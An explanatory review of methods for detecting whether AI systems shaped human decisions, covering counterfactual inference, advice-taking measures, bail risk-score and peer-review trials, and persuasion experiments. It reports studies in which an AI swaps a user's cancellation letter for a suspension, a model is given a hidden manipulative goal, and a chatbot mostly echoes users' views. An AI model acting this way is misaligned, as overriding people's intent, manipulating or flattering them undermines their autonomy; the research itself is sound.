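# Detecting whether a human decision was substantially shaped by an AI system

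## What it means for an AI to have shaped a decision

People now consult AI systems before they vote, buy, hire, diagnose and rule on other people's claims. Others often need to know how much the system changed the decision. Researchers have tried to find out through controlled experiments, interviews, stored records of what a person typed and read, statistical comparison with AI output, and marks that show where a text came from. These methods measure different things, and it is easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of another.

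In a hypothetical case, a benefits officer has to decide a disability claim with a sixty-page file. An AI system condenses the file to one page, mentioning that the claimant missed two medical assessments but leaving out a letter showing that he was in hospital on both dates. The officer reads the summary, refuses the claim, and cites the missed assessments in her decision letter. The claimant wants to know whether the AI caused the refusal.

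### Involvement, uptake and counterfactual influence

AI involvement means that someone used an AI system, or saw its output, before the decision. A server record showing that the officer opened the summary at 10.04 and issued the refusal at 10.31 is enough to establish it. Uptake means that something from the AI's output passed into the decision or the reasons given for it, as when the phrase about missed assessments appears in her letter. Counterfactual influence is the difference between the decision she made and the one she would have made on the same file without the AI.

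There is involvement without uptake if she opened the summary but distrusted it, read all sixty pages, and refused the claim because the claimant's savings exceed the legal limit, a point missing from the summary. If her letter instead copies the summary's sentence about the assessments, but she had also seen the savings and would have refused on that ground anyway, there is uptake without counterfactual influence on the outcome.

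Counterfactual influence can also occur where uptake is hard to find. If the officer would have granted the claim after reading the hospital letter, the summary changed the outcome by leaving the letter out, and comparing the summary's wording with the officer's will not reveal this.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use large language models (the technology behind chatbots) in real life, sets out rules for when a user's action counts as the result of AI influence, and these exclude anything the user did before the conversation. If an officer refuses a claim at noon and has a chatbot tidy the letter at one, the refusal is still her own.

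### The routes by which an AI acts on a choice

An AI system shapes a decision most visibly by displaying a recommendation, such as "refuse". It can also give reasons for that recommendation. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) found that, in the moral decisions it examined, AI answers without reasons hardly moved people, while answers with a justification produced about as much conformity as the opinion of a human majority.

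In the officer's case, the AI shapes the decision by selecting or summarising information, and a summary can steer a reader without containing any advice. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) compared summaries of media interviews and Amazon reviews with their sources and counted how often the framing changed, such as from neutral to positive. Most of the models tested changed it in 14.5% to 16% of cases, and one small model, Phi-3-mini, did so in 34.5%. Those models are old, and newer ones may do better. A summary's slant may not affect how much readers trust it. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment that varied whether a summary stressed harms or benefits and where it appeared on the page. Neither change altered how much users trusted the summary.

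Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, gives AI summaries of interview transcripts to the officials who decide asylum claims. EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims* reports that three barristers objected to the practice, writing that the ministry's AI tools create new text instead of indexing existing text, and "may 'filter out' crucial information" before the official decides.

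An AI can also shape a decision by drafting the text that carries it out. In one condition of *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), an AI replaced the cancellation letter people intended to send with one that only suspended the arrangement. Of 60 participants, 45 sent the substitute, seven sent a true cancellation and eight sent nothing. When the AI drafted what people had asked for, 88.3% sent a true cancellation. The study recorded people's final intentions only after they had sent the letter, so its data can't distinguish those who missed the swap from those who noticed it and sent the letter anyway.

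The system can also shape a decision by setting the default. If the officer's form opens with "refuse" already ticked, the claim is refused unless she changes the selection.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

Suppose the system does recommend an outcome, and officers' decisions match it 90% of the time. If 80% of officers would have refused the same claims unaided, most of that agreement would have occurred without the system, so the 90% figure overstates how much officers deferred to it.

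Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on reliance and described each trial as a sequence of the person's initial decision, the AI's advice and the person's final decision. An officer whose sequence is "refuse, refuse, refuse" and one whose sequence is "grant, refuse, refuse" both end in agreement with the AI, but only the second changed their decision. A count of final agreements doesn't distinguish between them, so 20 of the 22 studies had people commit to an answer before they saw the advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) includes the same requirement in its definition of reliance, by assuming that researchers have access to the person's own prediction from before the advice.

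Where nobody recorded a first answer, a comparison group that received no AI advice can be used instead. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses the share of unadvised people who disagree with the AI as the maximum possible increase in agreement, then calculates how much of that increase occurred in the advised group. With the officers' figures, 20% would have disagreed without advice and agreement rose by ten percentage points, so the AI persuaded about half of those who would have disagreed. If every unadvised officer already agrees with the AI, the method cannot detect any influence because agreement cannot rise.

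Even a recorded switch falls short of proof, because a second look at a file changes some minds with no AI present.

### The decision nobody can observe

What the claimant really wants is the officer's other decision, the one she would have made that morning with the same file, the same workload and no summary. The statistician Paul Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gave the standard notation for this. Let $u$ be this officer with this file, $t$ the condition with the summary and $c$ the condition without it. Let $Y$ be 1 for a refusal and 0 for a grant. The effect of the summary on her decision is

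$Y_t(u) - Y_c(u)$

She refused, so $Y_t(u)$ is 1. The summary changed her decision if $Y_c(u)$ is 0, but not if it is 1. But she had the summary, so nobody can observe $Y_c(u)$, which is what she would have decided without it. Holland called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

Giving an officer the same file a week later without the AI summary is a poor way to test whether the summary shaped her decision. The test assumes that her answer doesn't depend on when she is asked, which Holland calls temporal stability, and that the first reading doesn't affect the second, which he calls causal transience. These assumptions are reasonable for a light switch, but not for an officer who has already read the summary and signed a refusal, since both could influence her second answer.

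The way round the problem is to give up on the single officer and estimate an average:

$T = E(Y_t) - E(Y_c)$

Here $E$ is the mean over a population of cases, and the two means being compared can come from different cases. Suppose a ministry takes 400 files and tosses a coin for each to decide whether the officer gets a summary. Officers refuse 120 of the 200 claims with summaries (60%) and 90 of the 200 without (45%). The estimated average effect is therefore 15 percentage points, subject to chance differences between the two groups.

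The coin toss matters because, if officers chose when to open summaries, they might do so mainly for the longest files, which may be refused more often for reasons unrelated to the summary. Random assignment gives the two groups roughly the same mix of long and short files and of strict and lenient officers, and it also roughly balances differences that nobody recorded. It still does not show which of the 120 refusals the summary caused.

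In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) studied how AI recommendations affect hiring decisions. Their 528 participants had four minutes per round to choose three of five candidates for a job. Two candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, all with similar qualifications, and the fifth was plainly unsuitable. Participants were randomly assigned a simulated AI that favoured candidates either in line with racial stereotypes or against them. For high-status jobs, participants picked a mostly White shortlist about 90% of the time when the AI recommended only White candidates, compared with about 9% when it recommended only non-White candidates.

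Without AI the figure was 49%, but this comparison is less reliable because the round without AI always came first, so practice or fatigue could have affected it. The gap between 90% and 9% does not have that weakness. It is also far larger than any effect of the bare answers in the study of moral decisions, perhaps because the résumés were nearly identical and gave people little reason of their own to resist the AI.

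Evaluations inside government can fall well short of this design. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), the ministry chose two units for its 2024 pilot of the asylum summaries because they were available. The first phase compared 60 officials who had the tool with 15 who did not. The officials with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster, and the results of quality checks on a sample of decisions were similar in both groups. However, specialists had first removed the 9% of summaries they judged inaccurate or incomplete, so the pilot could not measure how a summary that omits a hospital letter affects a decision, which is the case a claimant would worry about most.

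None of the officials interviewed felt that the summaries had influenced them, but that is weak evidence that the summaries had no influence. In the hiring experiment, even participants who called the AI's recommendations poor were 44.6% less likely to prefer White candidates for high-status jobs when the AI recommended only non-White ones. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) accordingly treats people's opinion of the AI, their recognition of its influence and the actual change in their decisions as three separate outcomes.

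### Persuasion, manipulation and welcome influence

Showing that an AI shaped a decision does not settle whether the influence was objectionable. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), defines persuasion as any influence directed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. Rational persuasion uses relevant facts and sound reasons that the person can examine. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. The paper treats coercion and nudging separately, because coercion forcibly restricts the person's options and nudging changes how the options are presented, as a pre-ticked box does.

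The system would have used rational persuasion if it had pointed the officer to the rule on missed assessments and the relevant pages of the file, because she could have checked both. A false warning that her colleagues refuse all such claims would have been manipulation. If the hospital letter was left out by accident, the omission was neither rational persuasion nor manipulation, because it wasn't aimed at a refusal, but it may still have decided the case. Akbulut and colleagues supplied the aim in their experiments by giving the model a hidden goal.

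They also counted manipulative cues separately from changes in belief and behaviour, and found that the frequency of the cues did not consistently predict the size of those changes. So we cannot infer from a transcript full of pressure tactics that the pressure worked, or from a large change of mind that anyone applied pressure.

Influence can be welcome. If the summary had put the hospital letter at the top, and an officer about to refuse the claim had granted it instead, the counterfactual influence would have been just as large and the claimant would have been glad of it. Much of the research that Raees and Papangelis review counts a switch from a wrong answer to correct advice as a success. *Who's in Charge?* similarly holds that a user who weighs the AI's input and deliberately follows it has made an autonomous choice, even if it turns out badly. By contrast, Wilson and Caliskan (2025),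 in *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, worry about influence that people do not know about. On their account, the hiring results threaten autonomy whichever group the AI favours.

### Three senses of "substantially"

"Substantially" can refer to the size of the change. If an officer awards £60 a week but would have awarded £90 without an AI summary, the AI lowered the award by £30. A refusal has no such scale, so size can only mean how serious the consequences are.

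How much an AI shaped a decision can mean the probability that the decision would have been different without the AI. For a decision already made with the AI's help, statisticians call this the probability of necessity. Estimating it from the AI's average effect on decisions requires further assumptions.

Shaping a decision can also refer to the share of the reasoning that the AI supplied. This share is hard to determine from a finished document, because the AI's questions and suggestions may have shaped the goals and intermediate judgements. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) describes work by Kim and colleagues that breaks a joint task into requirements and traces each one back through the dialogue. Their findings suggest that the AI has little influence on the overall direction and more on the smaller decisions within it, which users do not always recognise as the AI's.

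An AI can shape a decision in one of these senses but not in another. An officer may paste in four AI-written paragraphs to justify a refusal she had already settled on. The AI then supplied much of the written reasoning, but the outcome would almost certainly have been the same without it. In the case of the missing hospital letter, the AI contributed no argument but may have changed the outcome. A system that trims nearly every award by 50p almost certainly changes each decision, but by an amount few people would call substantial.

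### Who asks

Auditors of AI products, whether or not they work for the developer, mostly want to know the average effect over many users, which a randomised experiment can measure. Google DeepMind used the methods of Akbulut and colleagues for the safety results it published with its Gemini 3 model. Election authorities need to know whether AI moved enough votes to change a result, which depends on the margin of victory as well as the average effect. Courts usually have to judge a single decision against a legal test of how much influence is too much.

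People who oversee officials have to judge many decisions, often from outside. *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a minister's written answer to a parliamentary question, states that asylum officials must read all the evidence before deciding, and that quality checks assess whether they considered every document. Open Rights Group, which wants the AI tools suspended, found in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026) that ministry experts had checked 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July. It also found that claimants are still not told that an AI summarised their case, so they have no reason to ask what the summary left out.

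## Experiments that give or withhold AI advice

In an experiment, the researcher decides who sees the AI's output, so nobody has to work that out afterwards. In one basic design, researchers ask each person for an answer before and after the advice. In the other, they give the advice to randomly chosen people and withhold it from the rest.

### Before and after, with and without

Psychologists call the before-and-after design the judge-advisor system. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) used it in *More Isn't Always Better* with 348 people from a crowdsourcing site. In one of their tasks, participants read a short profile of a defendant, predicted whether the defendant would reoffend within two years, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. An AI that was right 70% of the time then gave its prediction with reasons. To show that they had read the advice, participants had to pick out the features the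 AI had mentioned. They then predicted again.

Comparing the two predictions shows who changed their answer in each case. Tsuchiya and Baba used this comparison to test whether more AI advisers have more influence. People predicted more accurately with three AIs than with one, but five did not improve accuracy further. When the AIs all agreed, people followed them too readily, even when the AIs were wrong. A single dissenting AI weakened the pressure to follow the others.

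The with-and-without design, which the hypothetical ministry used on its 400 files, measures only an average effect. But it works when the advice arrives with the file, and it can detect effects that don't show up as a change of mind. For example, an officer who would have requested more documents might decide immediately because she has a summary. The summary changed her decision even though she never switched from one answer to another.

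### Weight of advice and the switching rate

When the answer is a number, the usual measure is the weight of advice, the fraction of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that a person moves:

$W = \frac{\text{final} - \text{initial}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial}}$

Suppose an officer first puts a weekly award at £40, an AI suggests £70, and she settles on £55. She has moved £15 of a possible £30, so the weight she gave the advice is $W = (55 - 40)/(70 - 40) = 0.5$. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it. If she had reacted against the AI and cut the award to £25, the weight would be −0.5.

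The result in that last case depends on the version of the formula. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) compares the measures in use and gives the weight with absolute values. That would turn the officer's −0.5 into +0.5 and hide her move away from the AI's advice. Either version can produce very large weights when the advice is close to the first figure. If her first figure is £69, the advice is £70 and she ends on £75, the weight is 6. An average over many people can depend heavily on a few cases like that unless the researcher drops or caps them.

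For yes-or-no decisions, researchers measure the switching rate, which is the share of initial disagreements with the AI that end in agreement. If the officer initially disagrees with the AI on 30 of 100 claims and then switches to its answer on 15 of those, her switching rate is 50%. Campagner and colleagues also use a version that divides the number of switches by all recommendations received, which would make her rate 15%. Two studies can therefore report very different figures for the same behaviour.

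A switching rate also doesn't measure whether the advice was right. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer, counting only those where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their first answer, counting only those where they were right and the AI was wrong. Suppose the AI was right in 20 of the officer's 30 disagreements with it, and she was right in the other ten. If she switches in 12 of the 20, her relative AI reliance is 0.6. If she keeps her answer in seven of the ten, her relative self-reliance is 0.7, and she has switched 15 times in total. An officer who settled every disagreement by tossing a coin would also switch about 15 times, but would score around 0.5 on both measures.

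These two measures need a known right answer. Whether an X-ray shows a fracture can be checked, but many benefit and asylum decisions depend on judgement and have no known right answer. The measures also capture something narrower than influence, because they separate good switches from bad ones. The officer's 12 good switches and three bad ones are all decisions that changed after she saw the AI's advice.

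### Where the measures break down

All these measures leave out the 70 claims on which the officer and the AI agreed from the start. The weight of advice is undefined for those claims because its denominator is zero, and the officer can't switch to the AI's answer because she already holds it. Advice can still affect how she handles them, for example by making her sure enough to skip a second reading of the file. Campagner and colleagues try to detect this by recording confidence before and after the advice, and treating a rise as a sign of influence when the person and the AI were both right. That helps, though people may also grow more confident because they have looked twice.

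The measures also fail if the officer sees the AI's view first, because she has no initial answer to compare with her final one. In that case, researchers need a comparison group instead.

Asking for a first answer can also change the second. Someone who has typed "refuse" may defend that answer, and someone who knows that advice is coming may put little work into the first attempt. Even a harmless-looking question can alter behaviour. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments in which people could decline to answer hard questions about films. Participants with no AI and no money at stake left 36%, 44%, 32% and 35% of questions unanswered in four of the experiments, but only 17% in the other, which asked people after every question how confident they were. The researchers suspected that the confidence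 question had encouraged guessing, and dropped it.

### Wrong advice and "I don't know"

In July 2026, Marcoccia and colleagues reported five experiments that mainly tested whether having an AI answer available changes whether people answer a question or say "I don't know". The researchers asked the 3,132 participants six questions about small visual details, such as the colour of a team's uniform or the vehicle a character drives. They chose details that their language model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong, because if the advice had been good, a fall in "I don't know" responses would only have shown that people were sensibly using a reliable source.

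In the first experiment, people without the AI left 36% of the questions unanswered, and people who could consult it left 6%. The live model sometimes failed to respond, so a second experiment used stored wrong answers. In that experiment, people without the AI left 44% unanswered, and people who could consult it left 3%. In the last experiment, the advice appeared on the screen whether or not people asked for it. They left 35% unanswered without the advice and 1% with it.

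People with the AI attempted more questions but got fewer right. Across the conditions without payment for accuracy, they got 9.2% of the questions right, compared with 27.5% for people on their own. The AI must therefore have displaced correct answers that people would otherwise have given. The researchers could detect this counterfactual influence, on at least 18 answers in every 100, without recording first answers. In the experiment that measured confidence, the average rose from about 30 to 76 on a scale of 100 with the AI.

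Money weakened the effect without removing it. When participants gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten for each wrong one, with a reminder at each question, they consulted the AI on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. They also left more questions unanswered, 8% instead of 2% with the AI and 41% instead of 32% without it. The researchers had predicted that the AI would reduce the effect of money on how often participants answered "I don't know", but it did not.

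Marcoccia and colleagues note that in earlier research people usually moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's answer, so this degree of deference is unusual. The task probably explains much of it. Few people remember details such as the colour of an animated turtle, so most participants had little knowledge of their own to weigh against the AI's answer. The model was also wrong almost every time, whereas stronger models the researchers tried often got most of the questions right. It remains untested whether people give up "I don't know" as readily when the advice is usually good, and the researchers did not record whether participants checked the answers elsewhere.

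### Convincing advice and unchanged donations

An AI can impress people who already have preferences without changing their decisions much. In a November 2026 experiment reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some participants first discussed the choice in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some had no advice. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

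People rated the AI's advice as much more convincing than the human advice, by about 0.9 standard deviations, but there were no statistically significant differences in how much they donated. The average donation was £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice.

This result is weaker evidence of no influence than it looks. Calculations from the reported statistics show that the data fit anything from a fall of about £10 to a rise of about £1 in the AI group, compared with the group that had no advice. Also, only people who were going to receive advice had to state a preference first, and that figure strongly predicted their final one. A person who has just typed "£30" may stay near £30 for that reason alone, so the design could have hidden some of the AI's effect. The comparison between AI and human advice does not have this imbalance, since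 both groups stated a first preference, and it showed no difference either.

The AI may have influenced people so little because it usually endorsed what they were already inclined to do. The chat records show it doing so in 87% of chats, against 47% for human advisers. When asked directly how to split the £97 prize, the model gave all of it to charity in 20 out of 20 attempts. In conversation, when it named a sum at all, it suggested £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Someone who later compared the transcript with the donation would find that they matched, partly because the AI had adopted the donor's view.

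A small average change can also include large individual ones. Two people who talked to the AI cut their donations by £73 and £96 from the amounts they first stated, and one who talked to a human adviser raised theirs by £72. The experiment cannot show whether the advice caused any of these changes.

### Equal accuracy, different errors

Advice can change how people decide without changing their overall score. In March 2026, Benk and Miller, in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, reported an experiment in which 290 people judged whether a given theme linked some of the words in a 16-word puzzle. A control group had no AI. Three groups received a recommendation from GPT-4, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group had the tools but no recommendation. The researchers fixed the AI's accuracy at 70%.

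They analysed the answers with signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell true from false from the amount of evidence the person demands before answering yes. Let $H$ be the share of real themes that someone accepts and $F$ the share of false themes that they accept. The function $Z$ turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, with 50% at zero. Then

$d' = Z(H) - Z(F)$

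measures the ability to discriminate, and

$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[Z(H) + Z(F)]$

measures the threshold. A lower $c$ means that less evidence is enough for a yes.

Suppose two players each judge 50 puzzles with a real theme and 50 with a false one. The first accepts 30 of the real themes and five of the false, while the second accepts 40 of the real and 15 of the false. Both make 75 correct judgements, but the second player has a much lower threshold for accepting a theme ($c$ is −0.16 instead of 0.51) and accepts three times as many false ones.

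Benk and Miller found a smaller shift in the same direction. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Compared with the control group, $c$ was lower by 0.19 with a bare recommendation, by 0.34 with an explanation and by 0.21 with the added tools. The group that had tools but no recommendation stayed close to the control group. People with more knowledge of the task discriminated better, but their thresholds were no more stable. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as exposed as novices, which is a rather strong claim given that all their participants were lay people working through 20 puzzles. The study gives firmer evidence that unchanged accuracy does not rule out AI influence.

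### Doctors who agree with the AI

In four studies by Campagner and colleagues, more than 300 clinicians, including trainees, diagnosed old cases from scans, heart traces or video clips, saw an AI's diagnosis, and then diagnosed the cases again. The table gives the results. The influence index in the last column is the clinicians' agreement with the AI after the advice minus their agreement before it, both corrected for chance agreement.

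| Task | Clinicians | Final agreement with the AI | Answers changed | Answers changed to match the AI | Influence index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy videos | 274 | 81% | 8% | 7% | 0.13 |
| Spinal X-rays | 7 | 72% | 24% | 19% | 0.27 |
| Heart traces | 21 | 79% | 10% | 10% | 0.18 |
| Knee MRI scans | 12 | 71% | 6% | 3% | 0.00 |

Agreement was high throughout, but this is almost no evidence of influence. The radiologists who read the knee scans were right 79% of the time on their own, and their AI was right 80% of the time. On yes-or-no questions, two readers with those accuracies and unrelated mistakes would agree on about 67% of scans without communicating, which is only slightly below the observed 71%.

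The same radiologists changed 6% of their answers, but only half of those changes brought them into line with the AI and the rest took them away from it, so it would be wrong to count every change of mind as the AI's doing. Some of the changes in all four studies may have come from looking at a case twice. In the endoscopy study, for example, clinicians watched each clip a second time when the AI's markings appeared. None of the studies had a group that looked twice without the AI.

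The X-ray study has the largest effect but the least evidence, with 84 decisions by seven orthopaedists on 12 images. All four studies used online questionnaires, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

### Judges with and without a risk score

In parts of the United States, judges receive a computed risk score when deciding whether an arrested person must post bail to be released. The Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and eight facts about their criminal history to rate the risk that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A local formula then converts the ratings into a recommendation. The assessment is far simpler than a language model, but courts have allowed researchers to give or withhold it at random in real cases.

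From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, gave judges an algorithm's score and recommendation in some cases and withheld them in others. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed the interim data. The researchers computed the recommendation for every case, including those in which the judge never saw it, so they could measure how often judges would have agreed with it anyway. Decisions matched the recommendation 69.9% of the time without the score and 75.5% of the time with it.

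The overall use of cash bail hardly changed. Based on case counts in a 2024 version of Ben-Michael and colleagues' paper, judges required cash in 25.2% of cases without the score and 25.6% with it. But when the score favoured release without cash, judges who saw it required cash less often, in 11% of cases instead of 15%. When it favoured cash, they required it more often, in 52% instead of 43%. These changes largely cancelled out, so comparing only overall bail rates would have missed the score's effect.

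In an early analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai and Jiang (2020) found signs that the score made decisions more lenient for women regardless of their risk, and stricter for men it rated as risky. They called this evidence only suggestive.

The final results confirmed that the score had a modest effect on decisions. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report that among people rated 5 out of 6 for the risk of new crime, 45% went free without cash bail when the score was available and 58% when it was not. This effect was not visible in later outcomes. The rate of new crime was 28% with the score and 27% without, and the time people spent in jail before their cases ended did not change significantly.

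*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial of the same instrument, covering 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. Utah judges made this decision from papers alone and were much harsher than the score, whereas the Wisconsin judges had been more lenient than it. Judges released 18.3% of people without cash bail when they had no score and 23.6% when they had one. Nearly all of that increase came from cases where the recommendation was release, in which the rate rose from about 20% to 28%. In the other cases it rose from about 15% to 16%.

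In both states, then, judges moved towards the recommendation, whichever side of it they had started from. Agreement rose by 5.6 percentage points in Wisconsin and by about six in Utah, so the score must have changed at least that share of decisions, allowing for chance error. It changed more if it also pushed some judges away from the recommendation. The gain is roughly a fifth of the decisions that would have gone against the score without it in Wisconsin, and roughly a tenth in Utah.

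The two trials measured slightly different effects. At the Wisconsin hearings, the prosecutor and the defence lawyer also saw the score, so part of its effect may have come through their arguments. In Utah there was no hearing, so any effect had to come through the judge's own reading. Both trials could also understate the score's influence, because the same judges handled cases with and without it. A judge who learns what the formula tends to recommend may start applying this to cases without a score. The analysis of the Wisconsin data assumes this did not happen.

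*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. One reason, according to RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?*, is that judges are generally free to ignore the recommendations and often do.

### Reviewers at two conferences

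Trials with language models have included professional researchers doing peer review, in which they judge each other's papers. Conferences are a main place to publish in computer science, so a reviewer's verdict can affect a researcher's career.

Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) ran a trial on 44,831 reviews for the machine learning conference ICLR 2025, reported in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* They randomly assigned about half of the reviews to a group that could receive AI feedback. An hour after a reviewer in this group submitted a review, a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 posted comments on passages that were vague, mistaken or rude. The reviewer could revise the review or ignore the comments.

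Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group, who received none. This 17-point gap slightly overstates the effect because it leaves out reviews that the system considered good enough already. Even if nobody in that omitted group revised, the rate for everyone assigned to feedback would be 22.4%, which is 13 points above the control group.

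Reviewers incorporated an estimated 12,222 of the AI's suggestions into their reviews, but the feedback had little detectable effect on scores or acceptance decisions. During the review period, 8.1% of reviewers who received feedback edited at least one score, compared with 7.5% of the control group, and the average change in scores did not differ significantly between the groups. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers that had at least one review in the feedback group and 30.8% of papers that had none, a difference that chance could explain. Someone with only the revised reviews could have correctly shown that thousands of them contained AI wording, but would have learned almost nothing about which papers were accepted.

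This is less surprising given the tool's design. The AI did not see the reviewers' scores, and its job was only to sharpen points that a reviewer had already made. The trial shows that an AI can rewrite the reasons for a decision without changing the decision, but it did not test how reviewers would respond to an AI that told them to reject a paper.

A trial at another machine learning conference, ICML 2026, randomised the rules on AI use instead of the advice. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, randomly assigned a subset of papers and reviewers to one of two policies. One banned language models. The other allowed reviewers to use them to understand papers and polish text, but not to judge the work. Reviews were 5.5% to 7% longer under the permissive policy. The average paper scores under the two policies were 3.31 and 3.32, and the acceptance rates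 were 27.0% and 26.5%.

In an anonymous survey of 1,486 people who had taken part in the reviewing, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, compared with 91.5% under the permissive policy. The trial therefore compared a group in which most reviewers used AI to one in which some did, which dilutes any effect. If the policy affects outcomes only through AI use, dividing the difference in outcomes by the difference in use roughly corrects for this. Half a percentage point divided by 0.69 is about 0.7 points, which is still very small.

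The correction depends on accurate survey answers, and people who break a rule may not admit it, even anonymously. A text detector classed 52.2% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 37.0% under the permissive policy, a gap of only 15 points. Dividing by 0.15 instead would turn the same half-point into about three points. That is probably too pessimistic, because a text detector can detect AI wording but misses AI help with reading, but it shows how much a null result depends on who actually used the AI.

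Reviewers also broke the permissive policy, with 36.5% of those under it reporting at least one prohibited use. The trial therefore measures the effect of announcing a rule, which is what a conference organiser needs to know, but it is weak evidence of what happens when a reviewer lets an AI make the judgement.

### From the laboratory to the office

The laboratory effects are mostly larger. Access to wrong advice cut "I don't know" answers by 30 points or more in several of the film experiments, and the AI's preference moved shortlists by about 80 points in the hiring experiment, while the risk scores moved judges by five or six points. Much of this gap probably arises because the laboratory participants had less to go on without the AI. The films were obscure and the résumés nearly interchangeable, while judges had a file, a routine and years of similar cases. The medical studies show some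 signs of the same pattern. Clinicians reading heart traces were right only 56% of the time unaided, and AI advice influenced them more than it did the radiologists, who were right 79% of the time. But the tasks and the AIs also differed, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

Few laboratory experiments study experienced professionals. Participants were novices in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Participants also usually face no consequences for their decisions, and in the film experiments, stakes of ten cents were enough to make people consult the AI less. Both gaps suggest that laboratory figures will tend to overstate AI's influence on trained people who answer for their decisions.

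The office trials, by contrast, may understate how much current AI influences decisions. A risk score provides only a few numbers and a recommendation, and the peer-review trials kept the AI away from the verdict by design or by rule. None of these trials tested a language model that reads the whole file and argues for an outcome. In the study of moral decisions described earlier, AI answers without reasons hardly influenced participants, but answers with reasons influenced them considerably. An official who receives a fluent argument for refusal might respond more like the laboratory participants than like the Utah judges.

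An agency can use the Wisconsin researchers' method to measure how much an AI shapes its officers' decisions. It would compute the AI's recommendation for every file, hide it from a random share of officers, and compare how often the two groups agree with it. A count of overrides alone doesn't show how often officers would have agreed with the AI without seeing its recommendation. The trial has to be large. With 200 files in each group, as in the hypothetical ministry's trial, chance alone would typically shift the difference in agreement by four or five percentage points, about as much as the risk scores moved the judges. The Wisconsin analysis used 1,891 cases and still had a standard error of two points.

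## Experiments on persuasion and manipulation in conversation

Unlike the trials in courts and at conferences, persuasion experiments use a language model that argues for an outcome. Researchers give a chatbot a position to defend, have people talk to it, and measure how far their views or actions move towards that position.

### How a persuasion experiment works

A participant might first rate the statement "The city should charge drivers to enter the centre" from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement). Researchers then randomly assign the participant to either a chatbot that argues for the charge or a control condition. Afterwards the participant rates the statement again, and some researchers ask for a third rating weeks or months later.

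Suppose both groups start at 40 on average, the persuasion group ends at 52 and the control group ends at 43. The estimated effect in points is

$(52 - 40) - (43 - 40) = 9$

Subtracting the control group's rise of three points removes movement that would have happened without the argument.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest studies of this kind, in which 76,977 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and a typical version of the chatbot moved people by 9.4 points, or 15.2 points among those who had disagreed at the start. Between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants dropped out after random assignment, which can bias the comparison if people who dislike an argument leave before they rate it again. The main results held when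 the researchers repeated the analysis with every missing person recorded as unmoved.

Individual responses vary widely around the average. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people for a new rating after every message from GPT-5. Of the 84 people whose ratings they sorted into two groups, 44 barely changed their ratings, while the other 40 changed theirs a lot early on and then partly reversed the change. The sorting method always divides people into groups, so the existence of two distinct groups is less certain than the wide variation in responses.

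### Choosing the comparison

If the control group watches an unrelated video, the experiment shows whether the whole experience of talking to the chatbot persuades people. It doesn't separate the effect of the chatbot's arguments from the effect of a friendly chat. In several studies, the control group therefore also talks to a chatbot, but about a neutral topic such as recycling.

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared talking to a chatbot with reading a 200-word persuasive message by the same model. Conversation moved people 2.9 points further than the message for GPT-4o and 3.6 points further for GPT-4.5. These gaps were 41% and 52% of the message's own effect, so reading alone moved people about seven points. The conversations also contained much more text than the messages, so the extra effect may come from more argument rather than the exchange itself. *Testing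 theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

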